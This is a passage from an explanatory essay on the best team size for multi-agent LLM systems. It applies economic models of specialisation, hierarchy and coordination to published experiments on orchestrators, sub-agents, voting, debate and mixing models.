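The subscript $n$ stands for the rate of change as the team grows. For $n^*$ to be a maximum, the extra benefit must also fall relative to the extra cost as the team grows.

Suppose one worker alone produces 100 units, and coordinating with each colleague reduces each worker's output by 10 units. The table gives net output per worker for three values of $\theta$.

| Workers | Strong learning ($\theta = 0.3$) | Weak learning ($\theta = 0.1$) | No learning ($\theta = 0$) |
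|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 113 | 97 | 90 |
| 3 | 119 | 92 | 80 |
| 4 | 122 | 85 | 70 |
| 5 | 122 | 77 | 60 |
| 6 | 121 | 70 | 50 |

A team of four or five does best when learning is strong. Specialization still makes each worker more productive when learning is weak, but never by enough to offset the coordination it requires.

Becker and Murphy illustrate the trade-off with children's doctors. Few specialize in one disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Some do specialize in liver disease or cancer, which take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat.

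### What copies have to gain

Becker and Murphy assume that workers start out alike and come to differ only by learning different things on the job. A team in their model can therefore benefit from dividing its work without inborn differences in talent, so the model does not fail for copies of an LLM merely because they are all alike.

For copies of an LLM agent, $\theta$ may be zero, because their weights do not change while they work. A sub-agent that has handled payments all day has the same general skill at payments as one that has spent the day on databases. If $\theta$ is zero, output per worker doesn't depend on team size, and the best team has one member as long as coordination uses any resources.

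LLM agents do learn in one sense, by reading. The online shop's payment agent has to study the payment code before changing it, and it can study that code more closely if it handles nothing else. But what it learns is easy to pass on. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes "skills", files of instructions that any agent can open. A short description of each skill stays in the agent's context, and the agent reads the full text only when a task calls for it. A company that has written down how to handle refunds therefore doesn't need a refund specialist, since any copy of the model can become one for the length of a task.

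Copying removes most of the gain from specialisation that Becker and Murphy described, but agents can still benefit from separate contexts, tools and permissions, from parallel work, and from different underlying models.

Separate contexts help when a subtask produces a lot of text that the main task doesn't need. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a customer support agent looks up an order while diagnosing a technical fault, and the order history adds more than 2,000 tokens to its context. A sub-agent can read the history instead and return the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. The summary adds no information, but it lets the support agent concentrate on the fault. The programmer Simon Willison similarly suggests that a separate agent can run software tests, which produce long output, and report only the failures.

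Dividing tools among agents can also help, because agents with too many tools pick the wrong one. Anthropic says trouble often begins at about 20 tools. In its example, a company connects three business platforms with 10 to 15 operations each, and a single agent confuses similar operations while three specialists do not. But an orchestrator then has to send each request to the right specialist and, like the parents with a sick child, it may not know which one that is. A single agent can also search for tools as it needs them instead of keeping every description in its context. By Anthropic's figures, this uses up to 85 percent fewer tokens and improves the choice of tools, so much of the gain from specialists is available without them.

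Specialised roles can also limit what each agent is allowed to do. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding tool, lists restricted tools among the reasons to use sub-agents. The shop might let only its payment agent charge cards, just as a firm might let only its treasurer sign cheques, even if others could sign them equally well. This limits the damage that a mistake elsewhere can do. Becker and Murphy's model leaves out this benefit, and copying doesn't weaken it.

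Many copies of an agent can work in parallel, but this doesn't always save time. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, three sub-agents with unrelated subtasks generally finish sooner than one agent doing them in turn. Over a whole job, though, Anthropic finds that multi-agent systems often take longer than single agents, because they use 3 to 10 times as many tokens for equivalent tasks. Anthropic considers the main benefit of parallel agents to be thoroughness, since they can follow more lines of inquiry than fit into one context.

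### Roles that exist only in the instructions

Many AI organizations copy the job titles of a software company. The designer tells copies of the same model to act as planner, programmer, tester or reviewer. A title gives an agent no new knowledge, so the theory predicts no gain unless the title comes with a different context, different tools or a different model.

The available evidence points that way but is indirect. In an Anthropic experiment, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic gives no success rates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the roles improved the software. In the experiments by Tran and Kiela and by Xu and colleagues, teams with separate roles had no clear advantage over a single agent. None of these experiments changed only the agents' role titles. A clean test would give two groups of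 agents the same context, tools and budget, and tell only one group that its members were specialists.

Role instructions may still be useful when one agent would otherwise have to follow contradictory ones. Anthropic's example is a support agent that should be patient and a code reviewer that should be critical. But some apparent benefits of a role come from the agent's context. Cognition says its code reviewer finds bugs because it works with a short context. Anthropic notes that a user can get a similarly unbiased review by clearing the conversation and asking the same agent again, in which case the review improves because the history is gone, not because the agent was given a reviewer role.

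Anthropic advises engineers to divide work by the context it requires rather than by the type of work. An agent that builds a feature should also write its tests, because it already has the information that a separate tester would need. One agent can research the Asian market while another researches the European market. Separate agents can also build the pages a customer sees and the code behind them, provided that someone has first fixed how the two exchange data.

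This is the reverse of a typical factory, where one worker cuts wire all day and another sharpens it. Human workers become good at an operation by repeating it, so it makes sense to group similar operations. An LLM agent writes its first test as well as its hundredth, but it has to read about each feature afresh.

### Google's comparison of five arrangements

The largest controlled test of these ideas is the comparison of the five arrangements by Kim and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The revised version tests nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The strongest models are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of the nine models was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, so the comparison covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and a benchmark, rather than the full 270.

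The common budget averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, and a single agent could take more steps to make up for working alone. The table shows the single agent's average score and how much two of the arrangements differed from it, as a percentage of that score.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
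| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software faults | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Using several agents instead of one changed results by an average of −0.3 percent across all benchmarks and multi-agent arrangements, but it made a very large difference on some tasks.

Kim and colleagues use the agents' records to explain the two extremes. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. The centralized organization assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did useful work. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation,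 another the company's filings and a third its operations. A single agent went through the same sources in turn and covered too few of them.

Financial analysis and Minecraft planning are about equally complex, scoring 0.41 and 0.42 on the study's scale from 0 to 1, so difficulty doesn't explain this contrast. The tasks differ in whether a step can begin before the previous one has ended. In Becker and Murphy's terms, extra agents raised the benefit of dividing the work in finance, but in Minecraft they raised only the cost.

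In the finance result, the independent arrangement scored 57 percent higher than the single agent, even though it had no orchestrator and its agents exchanged no messages. Parallel search alone could therefore provide more than two thirds of the centralized arrangement's gain, which leaves less than a third that assigned subtasks, communication and the orchestrator's checks can account for.

### Overhead and errors

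The study measures overhead in turns, meaning rounds in which an agent reasons and responds. The following averages cover all six benchmarks.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Turns per task | Overhead | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 |
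| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 |

Because the token budget was fixed, arrangements that took more turns had fewer tokens for each one. If every arrangement used the full 4,800 tokens, the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid arrangement had about 110. The study's figures for successes per 1,000 tokens don't fit an equal budget, so the number of turns is the safer measure. The hybrid arrangement also had the highest rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, at 12.4 percent, compared with 1.8 percent in the centralized arrangement.

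Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the averages, with $T$ for the number of turns and $n$ for the number of agents:

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

An exponent above 1 means that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, which is what Becker and Murphy assume about coordination costs in a large group. The curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, but very little data supports that extrapolation. These organizations had at most four agents, and at the same size the decentralized arrangement needed more than twice as many turns as the independent one.

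Kim and colleagues estimated error amplification from the agents' records as the extra work that coordination failures caused. The figure of 17 for independent agents therefore doesn't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent. The independent agents failed on 63.0 percent of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's 53.4 percent. The centralized arrangement, where an orchestrator checks the work, failed on 53.7 percent.

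### The 45 percent ceiling

The study's best-known result is a rule of thumb: once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks, adding agents tends to make things worse. It comes from a regression, a formula that predicts the success rate from the model's capability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. Two of its terms yield the ceiling. Let $P_{SA}$ be the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, and $n_a$ the number of agents. Leaving the other terms aside, the predicted effect of enlarging the team is

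$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial \log(1+n_a)} = 0.040 - 0.236\,P_{SA}$$

The effect is zero at $P_{SA} = 0.17$, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45 percent, and negative above that point. The economic reasoning is sound, since a group can't gain much on tasks that one agent already solves but still has to spend effort on coordination.

The exact value of the ceiling is less certain. The 0.040 in the formula could plausibly be anywhere from −0.074 to 0.155, and moving it across that range shifts the ceiling by almost one standard deviation. The 260 configurations also come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the term with −0.236 was no longer statistically significant. The single agent's score by itself remained significant, which they take as confirmation of the ceiling, but that term shows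 only that tasks on which a single agent does well are also easier for groups. A second term that also remained significant supports the ceiling better, because it suggests that error-prone arrangements lose most where the single agent is already good.

Individual results contradict the rule in both directions. In financial analysis, OpenAI's models scored 46.5 percent alone, slightly above the ceiling, and 79 percent in the centralized arrangement. On office tasks, where the single agent averaged 62.9 percent, the decentralized arrangement still gained 5.6 percent. On command-line tasks, the single agent scored well below the ceiling, yet the centralized arrangement scored a fifth lower. Still, the rule matched 94 percent of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. A high single-agent score is a reasonable warning sign, but whether the task can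 be divided matters more.

The regression explains only about 37 percent of the variation in success rates ($R^2$ = 0.373) in cross-validation, where it predicts configurations not used to fit it. A simpler formula with only capability, tools and number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures together add very little. Replacing the general capability index with each model's average performance as a single agent raises $R^2$ to 0.413.

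Neither overhead nor error amplification has a significant direct effect in the regression ($p = 0.611$ and $p = 0.658$), but either could still be harmful. Each measure has only five values, one for each arrangement, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of overhead from the effects of other differences between, say, a hybrid organization and a centralized one.

The formula is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out configurations, compared with 20 percent for a random choice and 54 percent for a formula based on capability alone. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the ones used to fit the formula. It can't reliably predict the success rate on a kind of task it wasn't fitted to.

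Kim and colleagues also conclude that the inefficiency of groups hurts most on tasks with many tools. They base this on a coefficient of −0.096 for efficiency multiplied by the number of tools. Taken by itself, however, a negative coefficient lowers predicted performance most for single agents as tools are added, because they have the highest efficiency. This is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The office benchmark, with 16 tools, also shows no heavy penalty for communicating agents. It is therefore still unclear whether dividing up the tools helps.

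### Mixing different models

Becker and Murphy set aside an older reason for specialization, that some people are better suited to some tasks. This reason can't apply among copies of one model, but it might in an organization that mixes models.

Kim and colleagues tried it on web research, first combining a strong and a weak model from the same company. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator over strong sub-agents scored 42 percent, while an organization using only the strong model scored 32 percent. With OpenAI's and Google's models, mixing made the centralized arrangement worse. In all three families, using the strong model for the sub-agents worked better than using it as the orchestrator, which is surprising if the orchestrator is seen as a manager whose judgement everyone depends on. The sub-agents do the searching on this benchmark, so their skill may matter more.

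Mixed groups did better in the decentralized arrangement, where the agents debate and vote. With OpenAI's models, the mixed group scored 53 percent, against 50 for the strong model alone. The mixed group also scored higher with Anthropic's models, 47 against 37, but slightly lower with Google's, 42 against 43.

A further 13 combinations, some of which mixed models from different companies, gave less encouraging results. Centralized mixtures scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than the same arrangement with only the strong model. Decentralized mixtures scored 2.0 points higher, and Kim and colleagues attribute most of that gain to the stronger member. These results come from a single benchmark and mostly from pairing a stronger model with a weaker one, so they provide little evidence about models with different strengths, such as one trained on law and another on medicine.

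A weaker model can also be worth including because it is cheap, and Anthropic recommends passing suitable subtasks to less expensive models for this reason. Economists call this comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more. For LLM agents, the price per token takes the place of the hourly wage.

### Anthropic's research system and later advice

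Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes an influential example of division of labour improving performance. An orchestrator breaks a question into parts and sends sub-agents to search for the answers in parallel. Anthropic reported that this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent, in a passage quoted by Willison, who had been sceptical of such systems until he read the article. The system did best on questions with many separate lines of inquiry.

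This comparison did not hold computing constant, since Anthropic's multi-agent systems used nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* reports that token use explained about 80 percent of the variation in performance. The sub-agents were therefore mainly a way to use more tokens on a question than one context can hold. That is an advantage if the owner is willing to pay for the extra tokens, but it comes from separate contexts and parallel work rather than specialised skill.

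The advantage seems to have shrunk as models improved. Anthropic reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, start sub-agents raised its score on the web-research benchmark BrowseComp by 2.8 percent over the best single-agent runs. The two figures come from different tests, and the later one is measured against the best single-agent runs rather than a typical one, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

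Anthropic's advice has become more cautious too. The company's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest pattern that could work. In October, its *Building agents* (2026) went further, advising companies to consider merging sub-agents back into one main agent. In several of Anthropic's customers' systems, a single agent with skills frequently produced better work than a team of sub-agents, often faster and at lower cost. It also frequently beat a single agent with all the instructions in one long prompt. One customer's agent had a dozen specialists, which slowed it down and made it hard to keep a consistent tone.

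Many of these designs copied the company's organization chart, with one sub-agent for each department. According to *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen 2026), departments then built sub-agents with overlapping duties, added contradictory rules, and tested their own part while nobody measured the overall result. One customer found a single agent about twice as fast as its previous multi-agent system. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, and people are more likely to ask for help with a design that works badly, so these cases don't show how often sub-agents fail. But Anthropic sells tokens, so it has no obvious interest in telling customers to use fewer.

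Anthropic still recommends sub-agents when a context is too full, when tasks can run in parallel, and when an agent struggles with its tools or with conflicting instructions. These reasons apply even if the agents are all copies of the same model.

This history runs against a prediction of Becker and Murphy's. In their model, the effect of general knowledge on the best team size is

$$\frac{dn^*}{dH} = \frac{B_{nH}}{C_{nn} - B_{nn}}$$

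The denominator is positive, so the sign depends on $B_{nH}$, which measures how much general knowledge adds to the value of an additional specialist. Becker and Murphy assume that this effect is positive, and the history of medicine supports them: at most 15 percent of American doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 percent by around 1990. With LLM agents, greater general ability often makes an additional specialist less valuable, because a stronger model can handle more tools and longer contexts by itself. But stronger models may also coordinate better, which the formula omits because its coordination costs don't depend on knowledge.

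Some tasks still reward a very large division of labour. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a computer can check line by line. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that one agent led the other 999 and that the work took 30 hours, compared with eleven days for Anthropic's first formalization in September. The September team had only dozens of agents, but it also used a different model, and the later team was repeating a task that had already been done once. The division of labour therefore can't explain the whole ninefold gain in speed.

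A formal proof suits this kind of division of labour unusually well. It consists of many smaller statements, and an agent can use a statement that another agent has proved without reading the proof. Each assignment is precisely specified, and a program can check the result. The agents are copies with no special skills, but adding more of them keeps increasing the gain from parallel work while each handoff takes very little work.

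## Limits to size: how many agents an organization can use

Coase thought that managers make more mistakes as their firm grows, but he gave no way to calculate where growth should stop. Oliver Williamson supplied one in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He argued that orders and information lose accuracy each time they pass between layers of management, and that this loss eventually outweighs the benefit of hiring more people.

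### Control loss in a hierarchy

Williamson illustrated the problem with an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous person's copy, and the last drawing showed a cat.

A firm in Williamson's model has $n$ layers, with one boss at the top and the production workers at the bottom. Every manager directs $s$ people, and each layer passes on only a fraction $\alpha$ of the direction it receives. There are $s^{n-1}$ production workers, and the share of their effort that serves the boss's goals is $\alpha^{n-1}$. If a perfectly directed worker produces $\theta$ units, the firm's useful output is

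$$Q = \theta\,(\alpha s)^{n-1}$$

Another layer raises output as long as $\alpha s$ is greater than 1. But it also adds wages, and a shrinking share of the work they pay for is useful.

Suppose each manager directs five people, each layer loses 10 percent, and a perfectly directed worker makes one unit. A unit brings in 2 after the cost of materials, and everyone earns 1. (Williamson's managers earn more than their subordinates, which makes extra layers costlier still.)

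| Layers | Staff | Useful output | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 31 | 20.3 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 156 | 91.1 | 26 |
| 5 | 781 | 410.1 | 39 |
| 6 | 3,906 | 1,845.3 | −215 |

This firm does best with five layers and 781 people. If each layer lost 5 percent instead of 10, the best firm would have nine layers and 488,281 people. Halving the loss multiplies the best size by about 625, so any prediction about very large organizations depends heavily on the loss per layer, which is hard to measure.

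LLM agents might lose much less information per layer than people do. Bartlett's volunteers saw only the latest copy of the drawing, but a program can give every agent the owner's original instructions word for word. Each agent uses tokens to read them, and it may still misjudge what the owner wanted.

AI organizations can also avoid layers. The 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a single lead, so instructions went directly from the lead to each agent. Williamson held the number of subordinates per manager fixed because people have limited attention. His argument for a maximum size doesn't apply to an organization that can grow by continually adding subordinates under one manager.

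### Competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* leaves the hierarchy out and asks directly how output per worker changes with the size of the firm. Imas and colleagues give every worker, human or AI, two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding or writing. Coordination is the ability to work well with others, for example by communicating clearly. In the paper's worked example, output per worker in a firm of $m$ workers is

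$$\frac{F}{m} = L \times e^{\phi m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{y} \times \frac{1}{1+m}$$

Here $L$ is the firm's competence. The second factor is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. With the paper's value of $\phi = 1.75$, it cannot exceed about 5.75. The third factor measures how much workers build on each other's output, where $y$ is their average coordination. The last factor accounts for each worker having to divide their attention among more colleagues as the firm grows.

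The last two factors combine to $(1+m)^{y-1}$, which shrinks as the firm grows if $y$ is below 1. Output per worker peaks where the proportional gain from dividing the work a little further equals this loss:

$$\frac{\phi}{(1+m)^2} = \frac{1-y}{1+m}$$

Solving for $m$ gives the best size:

$$m^* = \frac{\phi}{1-y} - 1$$

| Average coordination $y$ | Best size $m^*$ |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.78 | about 7 |
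| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.998 | 874 |

The value 0.78 is the average of the paper's invented human population. AI that only matches this average would work best in firms of about seven copies. As coordination approaches 1, small improvements in it have very large effects, much like small changes in Williamson's $\alpha$.

The formula for the best size doesn't include competence. Imas and colleagues illustrate this with coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, so one weak skill lowers it sharply, and a firm of these coders has a competence of 1.8. With $y = 0.75$, six coders produce 5.0 units each and twelve produce 4.8 each. If the firm instead hires equal numbers of coders and writers who score 1 at coding and 9 at writing, both average skills are 5 and so is its competence. Each worker in a firm of six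 then produces 13.8 units, but the best size is still six. Copies of one model can't raise a firm's competence this way, because they all have the same skills and the averages don't change.

According to this model, if an AI becomes twice as good at every task, a team of any size will produce twice as much, but the best team size will be no larger, because the model assumes that competence multiplies output equally at every size. In Becker and Murphy's model, by contrast, the best team size grows with knowledge.

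The best size maximizes output per worker rather than total output. By the same formula, a firm of 100 coders would produce only about 3.2 units per coder, but 321 in total, compared with 30 for the firm of six. An owner who can afford 100 agents and has many separate jobs should divide them into small teams. For a single urgent job, a large, inefficient team may still be better.

When $y$ exceeds 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best size. Imas and colleagues call such AI "supercooperative". At $y = 1.1$, making a very large firm ten times larger raises output per worker by only about 26 percent. But in a large enough market, even a small advantage lets one giant AI firm take over nearly all production. In a small market, the firm runs out of customers first.

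A firm that combines people and AI can grow in a self-reinforcing way if AI coordinates better than people. As the firm grows, it benefits more from replacing people with AI, which improves its average coordination and so increases its best size. If people still coordinate better, replacing them can cancel part of the growth.

All of these results follow from assumptions, and Imas and colleagues stress that they are not forecasts. They admit that the example's formula is somewhat ad hoc, chose $\phi = 1.75$ for illustration, and treat whether AI will ever pass $y = 1$ as an empirical question. Their general model allows other curves, but they still assume that the output of very large firms follows a power of firm size. This assumption builds in the possibility of unlimited growth, so we can't use the model to determine whether real AI agents will achieve it.

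### Whether copies escape the human limits

Imas and colleagues think copies of a model may escape the limits that stop human organizations from growing, since copies can share their whole context and need not have their own careers. Thousands of copies searching for a proof could try different approaches and immediately share whatever they verified.

Agents still have to read the text they share. If each of 1,000 agents wrote 2,000 tokens an hour for its colleagues, every agent would have to read about two million tokens an hour to keep up. A large organization therefore has to select what each agent reads, and the selection may leave out something important. Having identical weights helps agents understand messages, but not identify which ones they need.

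Present systems also coordinate worse than the argument implies. Imas and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI researchers, training agents as a team easily gets stuck with the agents working independently instead of dividing the labour. They also cite experiments in which adding agents brought only about half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer.

Better training might change this. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that developers will stop writing fixed roles for sub-agents and instead train models to start and coordinate copies of themselves as needed. Today's failures are weak evidence about such models. But better teamwork would not by itself solve the problem that agents with the same weights often have the same ideas.

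### How many independent agents a team is worth

Asking ten members of one family how they will vote reveals less than asking ten strangers. Survey researchers correct for this with a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, and Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply the formula to LLM agents. Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer, had found that people pull less hard on a rope in a group than they do alone. If $N$ agents give answers with an average correlation of $\rho$, their effective team size is

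$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Thirty agents with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about eight independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two.

The correlation may itself depend on the size of the team, so Bertalanič and Fortuna describe it with two parameters, $\rho_N = cN^{-\beta}$. This gives the share of its nominal size that a team is really worth:

$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N} = \frac{1}{1+c(N-1)N^{-\beta}}$$

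If $\beta$ is zero, the correlation stays the same as the team grows, and the team's effective size never exceeds $1/c$ independent agents. If $\beta$ is between zero and one, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of agents. It grows in proportion to the number of agents only if $\beta$ is at least one.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 agents, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They repeated parts of the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B, a larger Qwen model, a Qwen model that reasons before answering, and Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. The agents answered difficult multiple-choice questions and mathematical word problems. Each agent first answered alone and then had two chances to revise. Before revising, it saw the other agents' answers in the debate condition, only its own earlier answer in the self-correction condition, and answers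 to unrelated questions in the noise condition.

With Qwen2.5-7B, debate produced a $\beta$ of about zero on all three sets of questions. Thirty debating agents were worth about 1.2 independent agents on the two multiple-choice sets and 1.8 on the word problems. Thirty agents that did not see each other's answers were worth about six on the word problems, with a $\beta$ of about 0.25. Even that growth is slow, since 480 agents would be worth only about 14 if the fitted curve held for larger teams.

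Debate still improved accuracy, but agents improved almost as much by looking at the question again. This self-correction raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points and came within 3 points of debate. On the word problems, seeing irrelevant answers had about the same effect as self-correction, which suggests that the second attempt mattered more than the other agents' answers.

A small effective team size isn't always bad, because the formula counts thirty agents as one even when they all give the correct answer. In the debates on word problems, agents changed answers from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Some of the variety that debate removed had no value, because there are many ways to get a number wrong. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured whether agents were right and wrong on the same questions, teams on the word problems hit a fixed ceiling in every condition,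 including those without debate.

The paper also derives how quickly discussion makes agents agree. Let $d_0$ be the disagreement before the discussion, $k$ the number of colleagues whose answers each agent reads per round, $\tau$ the number of rounds, and $a$ the chance that an agent adopts the most common answer after seeing it from one colleague. Then the remaining disagreement is roughly

$$d_\tau \approx d_0\,(1-a)^{k\tau}$$

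Reading one colleague's answer in each of six rounds therefore has about the same effect as reading three colleagues' answers in each of two rounds. The derivation assumes that most agents already agree and that those who hold the most common answer keep it. Experiments matched the predicted correlation to within about 0.04. Limiting each agent to one colleague's answer per round doesn't protect the team's independence if the designer also adds rounds.

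Owners can measure these parameters using small teams. The curve, when fitted to teams of at most five agents, predicted the results for teams of up to thirty with an average error of no more than 12 percent. Of the changes that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, including changes to which agents talked to each other, only mixing different families of models raised a team above its ceiling.

### Counting channels instead of agents

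Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, count "effective channels", meaning sources of information that don't repeat each other. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way form one channel, and two that take different routes form two. Under the paper's premises, $K$ channels provide at least the following share of the missing information about the answer:

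$$1-e^{-aK}$$

Here $a$ measures how much a new channel tends to add. If $a$ is 0.5, one channel provides 39 percent, two provide 63 percent, four provide 86 percent and eight provide 98 percent. Returns diminish even if every channel is new, and an agent that only repeats an existing channel adds nothing. Yang and colleagues estimate the number of channels from the agents' outputs alone, so an owner can use the measure without knowing the correct answers.

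Researchers tested teams of up to 16 agents on seven benchmarks, using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The agents either voted or debated. Two different agents could match or outperform 16 identical ones.

One test changed only the agents' personas and kept the same pool of models. On school mathematics, varied personas raised the accuracy of sixteen voting agents from 89.7 to 92.1 percent and of eight debating agents from 75.4 to 85.7 percent. This is some evidence that role descriptions can help by making agents approach a problem differently, even without adding knowledge. The test seems to have used about 126 questions, so the first gain amounts to about three questions and the second to about thirteen. With two debating agents, varied personas lowered accuracy slightly.

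Mixing models helps less than the comparison of two agents with sixteen suggests. In one of their main comparisons, Yang and colleagues compare a mixture of three models with the average of the three working separately. An owner who knows which model is best would compare the mixture with that one. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) made that comparison in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* and found that mixed teams beat their average member but not their strongest on mathematics and knowledge questions.

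### Why a vote can waste a correct answer

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested teams of up to 30 agents with 13 open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. They separate two things that a larger team might achieve. If an agent answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent attempts is correct is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

The chance that at least one agent is right rises with every agent added, as long as each agent's chance of being right, $p$, isn't zero. A vote, however, approaches whatever answer the model gives most often. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40 percent of the time, a majority of 31 agents is wrong almost nine times out of ten, compared with six out of ten for a single agent, even though at least one of the 31 almost certainly has the right answer.

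The results show how much correct work a team can produce without using it.

| Questions | One agent correct | At least one of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 34.3% | 54.4% |
| The same with larger numbers (GSM-Hard) | 18.0% | 28.9% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 29.7% | 47.1% |
| Difficult knowledge questions (MMLU-Hard) | 52.4% | 67.7% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 83.1% | 88.4% |

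Voting captured almost none of this potential. Letting agents revise their answers helped far more, but the number of agents hardly mattered. On school mathematics, two rounds of revision raised accuracy by 26.5 points when an agent worked with one other agent and by 26.6 points when it worked with 29 others.

These figures probably overstate the value of revision for newer models. The prompts required the answer before the explanation, so most of the models had their first chance to reason in writing when they revised. A single agent with five times as many tokens also gained 12.4 points.

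Averaging worked no better than voting when the agents had to estimate quantities, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Thirty agents came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 33.4 percent of the time, compared with 31.6 percent for one. About 87 percent of the squared error came from biases shared by repeated samples of the same model, which averaging can't remove. A mixed team did help here, as five different models of 7 to 8 billion parameters did better together than any of them did alone.

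The best number of agents therefore depends on whether anyone can recognize a correct answer. If a program can check solutions, one success in thirty attempts is enough, but if the agents have to vote, most of the extra ones only repeat earlier answers.

### A peak at four agents

Becker and Murphy, and Imas and colleagues, both predict a curve that rises and then falls as a team grows. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for this curve in teams of one to eight agents in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*. All agents on a team ran on the same model, which was a small or large version of either Llama-3.1 or Qwen2.5. The agents had different personalities and areas of expertise. They spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said before, and then the first agent wrote the final answer.

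With the small models (7 and 8 billion parameters), adding agents only made results worse. With the larger ones (70 and 72 billion), accuracy often rose to a peak and then fell. The decline was steep on logical reasoning and milder on factual questions.

The decline might have come from the difficulty of reading a longer discussion rather than from coordination. Li and colleagues tested this by adding neutral text until the input had the same length for every team size. Qwen2.5-72B still peaked at four agents on abstract algebra, scoring 61 percent with two, 73 percent with four and 65 percent with eight, so long contexts alone can't explain the pattern.

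The peak is less certain than it looks, because each team answered 17 questions per subject three times, and four agents and eight differed by just four answers out of 51. Li and colleagues also state the rule only for teams they call "sufficiently driven", meaning that at least two team sizes do as well as a single agent. This excludes the common cases where accuracy falls steadily as agents are added.

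In this kind of discussion, each agent reads every earlier message before writing its own. Over three rounds, two agents write six messages and read 15 in total, counting a message each time it is read. Eight agents write 24 and read 276. Four times as many agents do about eighteen times as much reading, so large teams need some other way of sharing information.

### Managing the same agents differently

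In *The New Science of Managing Agents* (December 2026), Lattimer, Chong and colleagues proposed a field they call Agent Management Science, which draws on research on human organizations for ideas about how to arrange AI agents. They tested this approach with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics.

| Organization | Solved | Problems out of 23 |
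|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% | 8 |
| Team of four | 57% | 13 |
| Phased organization | 78% | 18 |

The phased organization addresses what Lattimer and colleagues call an "idea basin", the tendency of agents that work together to settle on one line of reasoning too early and stay with it. It explores alternative ideas and has a team check each promising answer. It solved more than twice as many problems as the independent agents, but its gain over the team of four rests on only five problems.

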